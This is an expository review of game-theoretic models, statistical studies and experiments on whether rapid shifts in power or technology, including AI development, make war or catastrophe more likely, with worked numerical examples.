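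The example explains negotiated peace less well than it first appears to. Each battle has an 18 per cent chance of causing a collapse, so both sides survive twelve battles only about 9 per cent of the time. In the other 91 per cent one side is destroyed, whereas nearly two-thirds of the wars in the historical count ended without total victory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev also expect their results to apply to other rapid shifts in power, but the advantage in their model lasts for only one battle, while a state with a new weapon would keep its advantage in later battles.

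### Arming in secret

Both of these models assume that governments can see each other's strength perfectly. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro drop this assumption in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than economic growth. In their model, one state chooses whether to invest in new arms, which take time to become useful, and its rival chooses whether to attack in the meantime.

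If the rival can see the arming, there is no war, because the rival tolerates a programme too small to be worth fighting over, and the first state won't start one large enough to provoke an attack. Deterrence is more credible the larger the shift would be, which nearly reverses the usual argument that large, rapid shifts lead to war.

If the rival can't see the arming, a state may hope to finish its weapons before anyone notices. The rival knows this, and may attack without good evidence. Suppose state A can start a secret programme at a cost of 10. If it succeeds, A gains 100 at the expense of state B. A strike by B would cost B 20 and A 60, and would end any programme that existed. The average gains and losses are then:

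| | B strikes | B does not strike |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | A loses 70, B loses 20 | A gains 90, B loses 100 |
| A does not arm | A loses 60, B loses 20 | no change for either |

Suppose also that B's spies find 40 per cent of programmes and never raise a false alarm. B will certainly strike if they find one, but its best choice is less clear if they find nothing.

If B never struck without evidence, arming would give A a 60 per cent chance of gaining 90 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 70, an average gain of 26. But if B always struck, A would have no reason to buy weapons, and B would be attacking a harmless country every time. In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict what the other will do. With these numbers, A arms about 29 per cent of the time, and B strikes about 72 per cent of the time when its spies report nothing.

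After such a report there is still a 20 per cent chance that A is arming. B's expected loss from waiting is 20 per cent of 100, or 20, which is also what it would lose by striking, so it is indifferent between waiting and striking. Four out of five of the strikes B makes without evidence hit a country that was not arming.

This problem is worse when strikes do B less harm. If B lost only 10 by striking, a 10 per cent chance that A was arming would justify a strike, and nine out of ten strikes without evidence would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their model, where more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. They illustrate the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

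Better spying can end the problem. If B's spies found 60 per cent of programmes, A would lose an average of 6 by arming, even if B never attacked without evidence. A would therefore not arm, and B would have no reason to attack.

The percentages make more sense as a measure of how unsure each government is about the other, since governments presumably don't decide at random whether to go to war. The model is also weaker where governments can change the chance of discovery. A country under suspicion can invite inspectors, and a nervous rival can spend more on satellites and spies.

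### What rivals know in a technology race

Better information does not always reduce danger when the technology itself can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a new military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system, that could give the winner a sudden, large gain in capability. In the model, neither state can attack the other. The danger is that a state neglects safety to win the race, and the technology then causes a disaster that harms both.

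Each state begins with some research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance k in the race is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. State i beats state j with probability

P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably better performance brings victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 73 per cent chance if m is 10. The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the chance that this doesn't end in disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its *enmity* if its rival wins safely. Enmity is a number up to 1 that measures how much the state minds losing.

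Making both states' capabilities public can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the gap between them. If the gap is large, the race is practically over and the leader can be careful. If it is small, both states cut safety to get ahead. This second effect is strongest when the better performer always wins. The winner's safety level is then its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent for a lead of 0.09, 50 per cent for a lead of 0.45 and zero for a lead of 0.9 or more.

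So a sudden breakthrough that put one state visibly far ahead would make this kind of accident less likely. It might also give the other state its strongest reason to attack, but the model excludes attacks, so it cannot be used to compare the two dangers.

When each state knows only its own capability, the weaker states take the most risks because they assume they are probably behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues use simulations to compare this private information with public information, where states also know each other's capabilities. They set enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Public information is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. It is safest, or at least never less safe than private information, if states do not know even their own capability, because they then cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them.

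This suggests that openness may be safer early in a project than late. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and effort was much more likely to succeed. In the model, however, decisiveness stays fixed throughout the race, and the states cannot drop out, spy, or choose what to reveal.

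The historical support is also thin. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in intercontinental missiles, and hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a case of a state running risks because it thinks it is losing, but they give no evidence that the hurry made American missiles less safe.

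### Visibility compared with speed

A slow programme gives spies more time to find it. If they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, a one-year programme stays hidden 80 per cent of the time and a five-year programme only 33 per cent. But a fast programme can still be easier to deter than a slow one if it is much more visible. With the gains and losses in the example of A and B, deterrence works once the overall chance of discovery reaches about 56 per cent, so a one-year programme that spies would find 80 per cent of the time would never begin. A five-year programme with a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year has only a 41 per cent chance overall, and could end in war.

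Being able to give up the programme can matter even more. When B's spies find 40 per cent of programmes, A loses an average of 43 and B an average of 20 because of suspicion. If A could demolish its facilities in front of B's inspectors, both would avoid these losses without B paying anything, and it would no longer matter how quickly those facilities could have produced a weapon.

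## Models of total risk: when faster change is safer

Most bargaining models are used to study whether a particular shift in power leads to war. They leave out the other dangers people face during the change. Some of these dangers grow with every extra year, and slow change takes more years, so whether it is safer overall depends on the sum of the dangers along each path.

### State risks and step risks

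In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes *state risks*, which accumulate the longer the world stays in a given condition, from *step risks*, which occur once, during the transition to another condition. An asteroid impact is a state risk because the longer the world goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the greater the total chance that one of a given size hits the Earth. The size of a step risk generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk and concludes that such risks create no presumption for or against delay.

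Faster progress shortens exposure to state risks, but it may raise a step risk by leaving people less time to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until a transition ends that danger. On the slow path, the transition comes after 100 years and, because people have prepared well, carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. On the fast path, it comes after 50 years and carries a 15 per cent chance. The probability of surviving is 0.998^100 × 0.95 on the slow path and 0.998^50 × 0.85 on the fast one, so total risk is about 22 per cent on the slow path and 23 per cent on the fast one. The fast path would be safer if its step risk were below about 14 per cent.

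That break-even point depends heavily on how dangerous the world is to begin with:

| State risk per year | Total risk, slow path | Total risk, fast path | Step risk below which the fast path is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 22% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 42% | 34% | 26% |

Two people can therefore agree completely about the value of preparation but disagree about how fast technology should change, because one of them thinks the present world is more dangerous than the other does.

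The example also assumes that the transition removes the state risk. If the risk of 0.2 per cent a year continued afterwards, an earlier transition would not reduce it, and total risk over the century would be 30 per cent on the fast path and 22 per cent on the slow one. The state risk would continue, for example, if an AI breakthrough left nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as dangerous as before.

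### How growth can lower cumulative risk

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suggested that the present danger might be temporary because humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt this economic argument under the same title. They consider *existential* catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, and begin with a model that contains no economics.

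In this first model the *hazard rate* δ, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, depends only on the level of technology A. Cumulative risk X is the hazard rate added up over all time, and the probability that no catastrophe ever happens is e^(−X). Since technology passes through each level once, one can add up the risk by level instead of by date:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology moves through level A. Doubling that speed halves the risk from each level. If a dangerous stretch of technology has a hazard rate of 0.4 per cent a year and takes 50 years to cross, it adds 0.2 to X, and the chance of getting through it is 82 per cent. If it takes 25 years, the chance is 90 per cent. People alive at the time might conclude that faster change is more dangerous, because it makes the hazard rate rise sooner.

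Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this model if current technology carries any danger. A world that stopped at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 5,000. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero even as technology advances, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration cannot make it more likely.

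This reasoning applies to the chance that a catastrophe *ever* happens. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades could accept it and still prefer slower progress, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. They also show that if catastrophe is certain in the long run, acceleration can make it happen sooner.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The first model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Technology makes a level of consumption A possible, the planner allows a fraction x of it, and the hazard rate is

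δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how much better technology raises the danger and β how much restraint lowers it. Progress is always dangerous in itself here, since α is positive. But β is larger than α, so a society that held its consumption constant and put all further gains into safety would grow steadily safer.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the planner accepts every new technology. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner starts to give up consumption for safety. The hazard rate rises and then falls, which the two economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that other economists have proposed for pollution. Acceleration then also helps because the prospect of a richer future makes the planner more careful now.

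Whether the hazard rate falls quickly enough depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and humanity may survive indefinitely, but if it is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain even under the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with common estimates in macroeconomics. Those estimates come from how people behave with ordinary incomes, and the model extends them to societies many times richer.

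Their simulation begins in 1949 and sets today's hazard rate at about 0.1 per cent a year. The rate rises by 2 per cent a year until around 2049 and then falls. Humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on. With these settings, technology improves by 2 per cent a year in the long run, but consumption grows by only 0.8 per cent because the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption. The result therefore depends on regulation becoming very strict.

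In the simulation, a sudden leap of ten years' worth of technology today would raise the chance of survival from 65 to about 65.7 per cent. A step risk of just over 1 per cent from the leap itself would cancel this gain.

Several objections concern the planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter points out that governments, however rich, may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Racing companies are another problem. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and find that above a certain market size they race even though each would expect to be worse off if it succeeded. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe on one side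 of that market size and lowers it on the other.

Humans may also not be making policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that a highly capable AI runs the economy with values fixed before anyone realised that rising consumption was dangerous. The AI might underestimate the risk and do nothing about it, so no increase in wealth would lead to the safety spending that the Kuznets curve requires.

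According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's model made consumption the source of danger, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. This objection has less force against the 2024 version, in which the danger rises with technology even if the share of consumption that the planner allows stays the same.

### When the danger comes from the change itself

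So far the hazard rate has depended on what technology exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model *transition risk*, their name for step risk, by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how the hazard rate responds to the speed of change. With policy held fixed, going through a range of technology twice as fast multiplies the total risk from that range by 2^(ζ − 1), so the risk halves if ζ is 0 and doubles if ζ is 2.

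When ζ is exactly 1, the speed of change doesn't affect total risk. Each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, where pulling faster brings the danger forward but doesn't change the odds per pull. A permanent halt can still be safer, even though a slowdown doesn't help, because it avoids the risks of later technologies.

If ζ is above 1, discoveries are more dangerous when they arrive together than when they arrive one at a time. This seems a natural way to describe a breakthrough that overwhelms the institutions meant to deal with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a planner who already restricts consumption would respond to faster change with more restraint, so a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), or 3 if β and γ are both 2. They admit that their formula favors speed because it assumes one safety effort protects against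 all simultaneous experiments. Testing wastewater for new diseases provides this kind of shared protection, but protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own.

In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers risk. According to a passage from this version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest rate can be finite when transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed.

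A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that at today's speed a dangerous period adds 0.10 to cumulative risk through state risk and 0.05 through transition risk, and that ζ is 2. At twice the speed, the contributions are 0.05 and 0.10, so the total is still 0.15. The total is lowest, just over 0.14, at about 1.4 times today's speed. It rises to 0.225 at half speed or at four times the speed. Some acceleration lowers the total in this example, but a very sudden jump adds far more risk than a slightly slow pace.

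2PM omits most of this and tells executives that risk "is outrun". Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) were more careful in a talk on AI policy. They said that someone who wants only to reduce cumulative risk should prefer faster AI development under three conditions: AI speeds up technology across the board, the danger rises not much more than in proportion to speed, and policymakers balance consumption against safety optimally. They added that the result is not an argument against strictly regulating how people use AI or slowing particular kinds of AI. The third condition is hard to meet, and a rapid change in who holds power could undermine it.

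### Safety work that nobody can hurry

Acceleration can also raise total risk if protective measures don't speed up with the rest of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. The denominator represents laws and protective tools that improve at a fixed pace, however fast other technology advances. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

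Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had made a similar point without the mathematics in a 2013 post. He leaned towards the view that worlds with slower economic growth have a better chance of building safe AI. A richer world can put more people and computers to work on AI, and he thought that building a powerful AI without much regard for safety was easier to split among many researchers than working out how to make one safe, which requires more steps done in sequence.

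Suppose that building an unsafe system takes 4,000 researcher-years of work, which can be divided among any number of people, and that the theory behind a safe one takes 30 years because its discoveries must be made one after another. 100 researchers would finish the unsafe system in 40 years, ten years after the theory is complete, but 200 would finish it in 20 years, ten years before the theory is complete. Yudkowsky did not recommend trying to slow the economy, because any such effort would have a tiny effect and many ways of doing it would be risky.

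One reply is that growth also pays for safety researchers, and some of their work can be split among many people. Another is that people in growing economies may be more willing to cooperate because they aren't fighting over a fixed amount, and cooperation between governments might matter more for safe AI than a few extra years. A poorer world would also spend longer exposed to nuclear war and pandemics. These replies weaken the case for slow growth in general. They do less to weaken the case for slowing AI alone, which would leave most of the benefits of growth in place.

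Gan (2026) studies that narrower choice in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. State hazard comes from running the current system, and step hazard comes from training a stronger one. Step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast, so slowing down adds state hazard without reducing step hazard. Extra time helps only if researchers use it to learn how to make later systems safer.

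Whether faster development is safer depends on the size of that benefit. Gan takes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) splits the same figure equally between state and step hazard. If development took twice as long without any further safety research, the state part would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 88 per cent. But in a similar model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been. A year of research before a full-speed advance would then lower the chance of catastrophe to about 39 per cent, not counting the danger during that year.

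A fast transition can thus follow a long period of preparation. In one of Gan's plans, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats the full-speed path. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to the original pace, and it can use the difference for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet set limits on monthly risk and on delay, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent.

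These percentages come from judgements and assumptions. As Gan emphasises, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Delay can also be valuable when nobody yet knows whether a technology is harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time. In the model, the best adoption path is gradual and usually speeds up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, even though each year of delay then gives up more of its benefits.

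Suppose that a technology has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 a year and a 20 per cent chance of causing harm of 30 a year, and that nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 2 a year on average, or 20 over ten years. If people will learn after one year whether the technology is good, even if nobody adopts it, then waiting that year and adopting it only if it is good is worth 72 on average over the same ten years. If adoption were reversible, immediate use would be slightly better, at 74, because a bad technology would do only one year of damage.

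If the harm shows up only in use, however, society learns nothing by waiting and would do best to start with a small trial. In this example, a trial at a tenth of full scale, followed by full adoption if no harm appears, is worth about 67, even if the trial itself is irreversible. Waiting a year without a trial is worth only 18.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by doing with learning by waiting, the kind they find in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. In their own model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up an irreversible technology. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others or stand to gain too much from success. They show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and changes as evidence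 comes in.

The cap works because the company is free to go more slowly. The company cares less about harm than society does, so if it does slow down, it must see some value in waiting, and society benefits from that caution too. Among rules with the same guarantee, this is the only one that a regulator would never later have reason to replace, provided the number of technology levels is finite. The right speed could still be high, since it depends on how much there is to learn and how much is lost by delay.

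In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a society that doesn't use the technology loses only the benefits it might have had. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to this assumption in other work, because a stagnant world may already be in danger. Anyone setting a speed limit for an AI system that could prevent pandemics would have to account for the pandemics that happen while people wait.

### Cooperation when the rules keep changing

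Rapid change may also make rivals less willing to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each could do better in any one round by cheating. They cooperate because a player who cheats loses the other's cooperation in later rounds, and that threat is weak if the game is unlikely to last.

Suppose that mutual cooperation brings each player 3 a year, mutual cheating brings 1, and a player who cheats while the other cooperates gets 20 once. With a discount factor of 0.96, cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance that the same game continues next year is at least 93 per cent. If new technology remakes the game more often than about once every fifteen years, both players cheat. If cheating brings 5 instead of 20, cooperation survives even when the chance of continuing is only 52 per cent.

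Real rivals also have to work out what the new game is. They may not know what the other side gains by cheating or whether it can hide what it does, and it is hard to reward cooperation and punish cheating when neither side can tell them apart. A large but familiar kind of change, such as cheaper shipping, is different because people can account for it in their agreements.

Unpredictability therefore threatens cooperation more than speed itself does. A quick change with a known outcome can even help, if the new rules give both sides more reason to cooperate. Nuclear weapons changed relations between the great powers within a few years, and once both superpowers understood that neither would survive an all-out war, they had a strong common interest in avoiding one.

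## Statistical studies of power shifts and war

The bargaining models specify how far power must shift in a given time before war becomes certain, so it matters how quickly power has shifted in practice. Most estimates of this speed rely on the Correlates of War project, which lists wars since 1816 and publishes an index of each state's capabilities. The index averages a state's shares of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, energy use, population and urban population. Krainin reports that Powell examined these data for 1816 to 1990 and found that the largest shift between two great powers in a single year was 6.8 per cent. Only 0.73 per cent of pairs of states that were not at war shifted by more than 5 per cent in a year.

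Ordinary economic growth therefore rarely meets the one-period condition for war. Even if a 6.8 per cent shift in capabilities raised a state's chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points, very patient governments would be certain to fight only if war would destroy less than about 6.4 per cent of the prize. But slow growth can add up. Six years at 5 points a year make 30 points, which is enough to make very patient governments fight even if war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A smaller shift is also enough if the rising state can dictate terms, as in the earlier example, where 2.4 points in a year led to war.

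### Growth rates and the great powers

One might expect fast-growing challengers to fight more wars, but growth affects the two sides in opposite ways. Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, model a rising state that can demand concessions and a declining state that can give way or resist. War happens only if both are willing to fight. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, derives the moment at which the declining state stops resisting. If that state is neutral about risk, the moment is

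t* = 1 − √(12C / γ)

Here t runs from −1 at the start of the transition to 1 at the end, C is the cost of war and γ is the rising state's relative growth rate. Suppose the transition takes twenty years and war would cost the declining state 1 per cent of the whole prize's value over that time. The declining state will resist for about ten years if growth raises the share that the rising state could expect from a war from 46 to 54 per cent, and for about thirteen years if growth raises it from 42 to 58 per cent.

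Faster growth thus gives the declining state a longer period in which it would rather fight than give way. But Kim and Morrow find that, for typical values, it makes the rising state less willing to fight at any given moment, since it has more to gain by waiting. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect the fastest risers to fight the most wars. It more clearly predicts that war is more likely when both sides expect it to do them little harm, and when the rising state is dissatisfied and inclined to take risks. Overtaking the rival is not especially important either. A predictable rise to 70 per cent of the rival's strength should affect the rising state's demands in the same way as a rise to 130 per cent.

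Kim and Morrow also conclude from their statistical analysis that a measure of a state's strength has to include support from its allies. A declining state can recruit allies, so a rising state may not overtake it in total strength until years after passing it in soldiers and steel production. This complicates any measure of how fast power shifts, because a treaty can change the balance of power in a day while every country's capabilities stay the same.

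Military plans may matter more than growth rates. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous*, compared twelve shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. Lee included a pair of states if the weaker state's gross domestic product changed by at least 20 per cent relative to the stronger's over roughly a decade, and if the declining state's planners saw the other as their main enemy in a region. Lee distinguishes two strategies of attack: *manoeuvre*, in which an army tries to paralyse the enemy quickly by going around or through its defences, and *attrition*, in which it wears the enemy down in one battle after another.

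| Declining state | Rising state | Period | Decliner's strategy | Who started a war, in Lee's coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Germany | 1860–1870 | manoeuvre | France |
| Japan | Russia | 1880–1904 | manoeuvre | Japan |
| Germany | Russia | 1890–1914 | manoeuvre | Germany |
| Germany | Soviet Union | 1925–1941 | manoeuvre | Germany |
| Japan | United States | 1933–1941 | manoeuvre | Japan |
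| Austria-Hungary | Russia | 1890–1914 | attrition | Austria-Hungary |
| France | Germany | 1880–1914 | attrition | Germany |
| Britain | Germany | 1890–1914 | attrition | Germany |
| France | Germany | 1929–1939 | attrition | Germany |
| Britain | Germany | 1925–1939 | attrition | Germany |
| Britain | United States | 1860–1914 | attrition | no war |
| Russia | Germany | 1870–1890 | attrition | no war |

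All five declining states with a manoeuvre strategy attacked. Lee also expected shifts to pass peacefully when the declining state had only an attrition strategy, but only two of those seven did. Lee counts a case as explained only if a theory correctly predicts both whether war occurred and who started it. By that standard, military strategy explains seven of the twelve cases and power transition theory explains two, while random guessing would get about three right.

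Lee's reasoning suggests how a slow economic decline can lead to a sudden military one. A manoeuvre strategy relies on a weak point in the enemy's defences. As the rising state grows, it can afford the troops to defend that point, and the declining state may then have to plan for a long, expensive war instead of a short, cheap one. The strategy also requires secrecy, which makes a deal harder because a rising state that doesn't know how vulnerable it is will offer too little.

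The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, though, because all twelve shifts were fairly fast. The peaceful shifts lasted 20 and 54 years and some of the others only 8 or 10, but war itself shortened the others, because each of those periods ends in the year its war began. Eight of the ten wars in the table were also parts of the two world wars, so they are far from independent evidence. Lee chose pairs in which one state already saw the other as its main enemy, so the rate of ten wars in twelve cases greatly overstates how often power shifts lead to war.

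Another objection is that governments that already want a war will look harder for a plan to win it quickly. Lee replies that they often cannot find one, because finding one takes good intelligence and gifted strategists. If they always could, there would be no wars of attrition.

### Shifts that leaders expect

A government considering a preventive war cares about the future balance of power, which recent growth may predict poorly. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, proposed that the motive for such a war depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to fall, how likely they think a later war is, and whether they could win now with acceptable losses. Leaders who expect a rapid decline might therefore still see little reason to attack a country they don't expect to fight later.

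Observed changes in power can badly mislead a researcher who wants to test whether expected shifts in power cause war. Suppose B attacks A in 1910 to prevent a rise in A's power that both governments expect by 1915, and B wins. The records for 1910 show almost no change, and those for 1915 show that A has become weaker. In a comparison of wars with observed growth, this war would appear unrelated to a rising power, although the expected rise was its only cause.

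Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to solve this problem with a statistical model that forecasts each state's future power. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war goes up, other states become more likely to start a war against it. This supports the basic logic of preventive war, but the finding concerns the size of the expected rise and doesn't show that the same rise is more dangerous over two years than over ten. Leaders may also have feared a rise that the model did not predict, or overlooked one that it did.

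### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are a closer parallel to a technological breakthrough than economic growth is, because a country's first few weapons can greatly change its position. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. It found that states were more likely to do either if the two countries had fought before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests conflicted. None of these factors measures how quickly the programme was advancing.

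Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate a coefficient of 2.845 for past violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't test the finding on new cases.

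Fuhrmann and Kreps found no evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks. Some cases in Fuhrmann's later survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, are hard to reconcile with this finding. The United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the likely military consequences, and India decided against bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. This may be because the earlier data include attacks that governments considered but didn't carry out. If researchers count these together with actual attacks, a government that drops its plan because it fears the consequences is counted the same as one that goes ahead.

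Most of the actual attacks also took place during wars that were already under way, so they are weak evidence that nuclear programmes start wars. Good Authority, a political science website, counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. That count predates the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. The 1981 raid killed eleven people, according to Fuhrmann, which is far short of the kind of war that the bargaining models describe.

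Sobek, Foster and Robison compared countries with and without nuclear weapons programmes and found that the risk of attack rises as a country gets closer to a weapon, especially during a territorial dispute. Once the country has a weapon, the risk falls sharply, though not below the risk for countries that never tried to get one. They point out that a nuclear programme changes the balance of power slowly, which gives rivals time to attack before the programme is complete.

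This finding gives a country with a programme a reason to hurry. Suppose a rival has a 3 per cent chance of attacking in each year that the country is close to a weapon. The total chance of an attack is 14 per cent if this stage lasts five years, but 6 per cent if it lasts two. The faster programme might alarm the rival more, but the rival's yearly chance of attacking would have to rise to about 7 per cent to cancel the benefit of finishing early.

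The initial gap in strength between the two countries also matters. In *Unfair Fights*, Schub examined 113 episodes in which a state faced a rival with a nuclear programme, and 16 in which one major power could expect another to grow stronger. When the two sides were nearly equal at the start, as Egypt and Iraq were, the declining state had about a 16 per cent chance of starting a conflict. When the declining state was far stronger, as the United States was compared with Iraq, the chance was on average 21 percentage points higher.

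Schub's explanation is that a state loses less by fighting a weak opponent, so a smaller expected shift is enough to make an attack worthwhile, as in Powell's model. The finding counts against the view that rivals are in most danger when they are nearly equal. But almost nine in ten of the episodes involve nuclear programmes, so the finding is weaker evidence about economic competition between great powers. Schub includes the duration of each shift only as a control variable, so the main result concerns inequality rather than speed.

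### What the data leave out

Capability indices measure technological jumps poorly. The Correlates of War index counts soldiers and steel production but not atomic bombs. It includes the money spent developing a weapon in military spending, whether or not the weapon works. Powell's figure of 6.8 per cent is therefore a record for changes in armies, industry and population, and a new weapon could shift power much faster without the shift appearing in the data.

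Even for ordinary military strength, the standard ratio of two states' capabilities predicts who will win a dispute no better than random guesses, according to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, a summary of more recent research. Researchers used machine learning to build a better score from the same data. When power is measured with this score, conflict is most likely when the state that benefits less from the existing arrangement has most of the power, which is close to the mismatch that Gilpin described.

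Measurement errors are a bigger problem for studies of speed than for studies of strength, because a rate of change is the difference between two uncertain numbers. Suppose each year's estimate of a state's share of power is typically wrong by 2 percentage points, and the errors are independent. The estimated change from one year to the next will then typically be wrong by about 2.8 points, which could easily hide a real change of one point. Random errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so a study that finds no link between fast growth and war may have measured growth too imprecisely to detect one.

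Shifts in power that governments avoid for fear of war are missing from the data, and they may matter most. Chadefaux argues that governments can give up some of their strength to avoid a war, and Debs and Monteiro argue that the threat of attack can stop them from arming at all. Suppose that 100 governments could each make a rapid military advance, and that 60 of them would be attacked if they tried. If 55 of those 60 realise this and hold back, researchers will observe 45 rapid advances and 5 wars. They would estimate the chance of war at 11 per cent, although it would be 60 per cent if all 100 governments went ahead.

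Even when a dangerous shift in power enters the data, compensation can make it look harmless. In the 1990 negotiations over German unification, the Soviet Union accepted the inclusion of the former East Germany in NATO, the American-led alliance, in return for concessions that included large loans. If a dataset recorded only the change in power and the absence of war, the shift would appear never to have posed a danger.

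Selection can also make rapid shifts look more dangerous than they are. A government that already expects a war has a strong reason to arm as fast as it can, so rapid shifts and wars would often occur together even if the speed of the shift did not affect the decision to fight.

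## Laboratory experiments and policy exercises

Researchers who study past wars cannot control how power shifted. In a laboratory, an experimenter can decide how power will shift, tell both players beforehand and change one feature at a time. Two people bargain over money, knowing that one of them will soon become stronger. The other can "fight" by refusing an offer. Both then pay a fee, and a lottery decides who gets everything. The instructions describe offers and lotteries rather than countries and wars, so players respond mainly to the payoffs.

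### When the future is likely to arrive

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), the political scientist Dustin Tingley tested Fearon's model of preventive war on 72 students. In each period, a rising player proposes how to divide a prize of one point, worth one dollar. If the declining player accepts, the pair may go on to divide another prize. If the declining player refuses, each loses 0.2 points and a lottery awards one of them that prize and all later ones. The rising player has a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first period and 70 per cent from the second period on.

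After each period, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue, with a 30 per cent chance of continuing for half the students and a 70 per cent chance for the other half. This chance works like a discount factor, because payoffs in later periods count for less when those periods may never happen.

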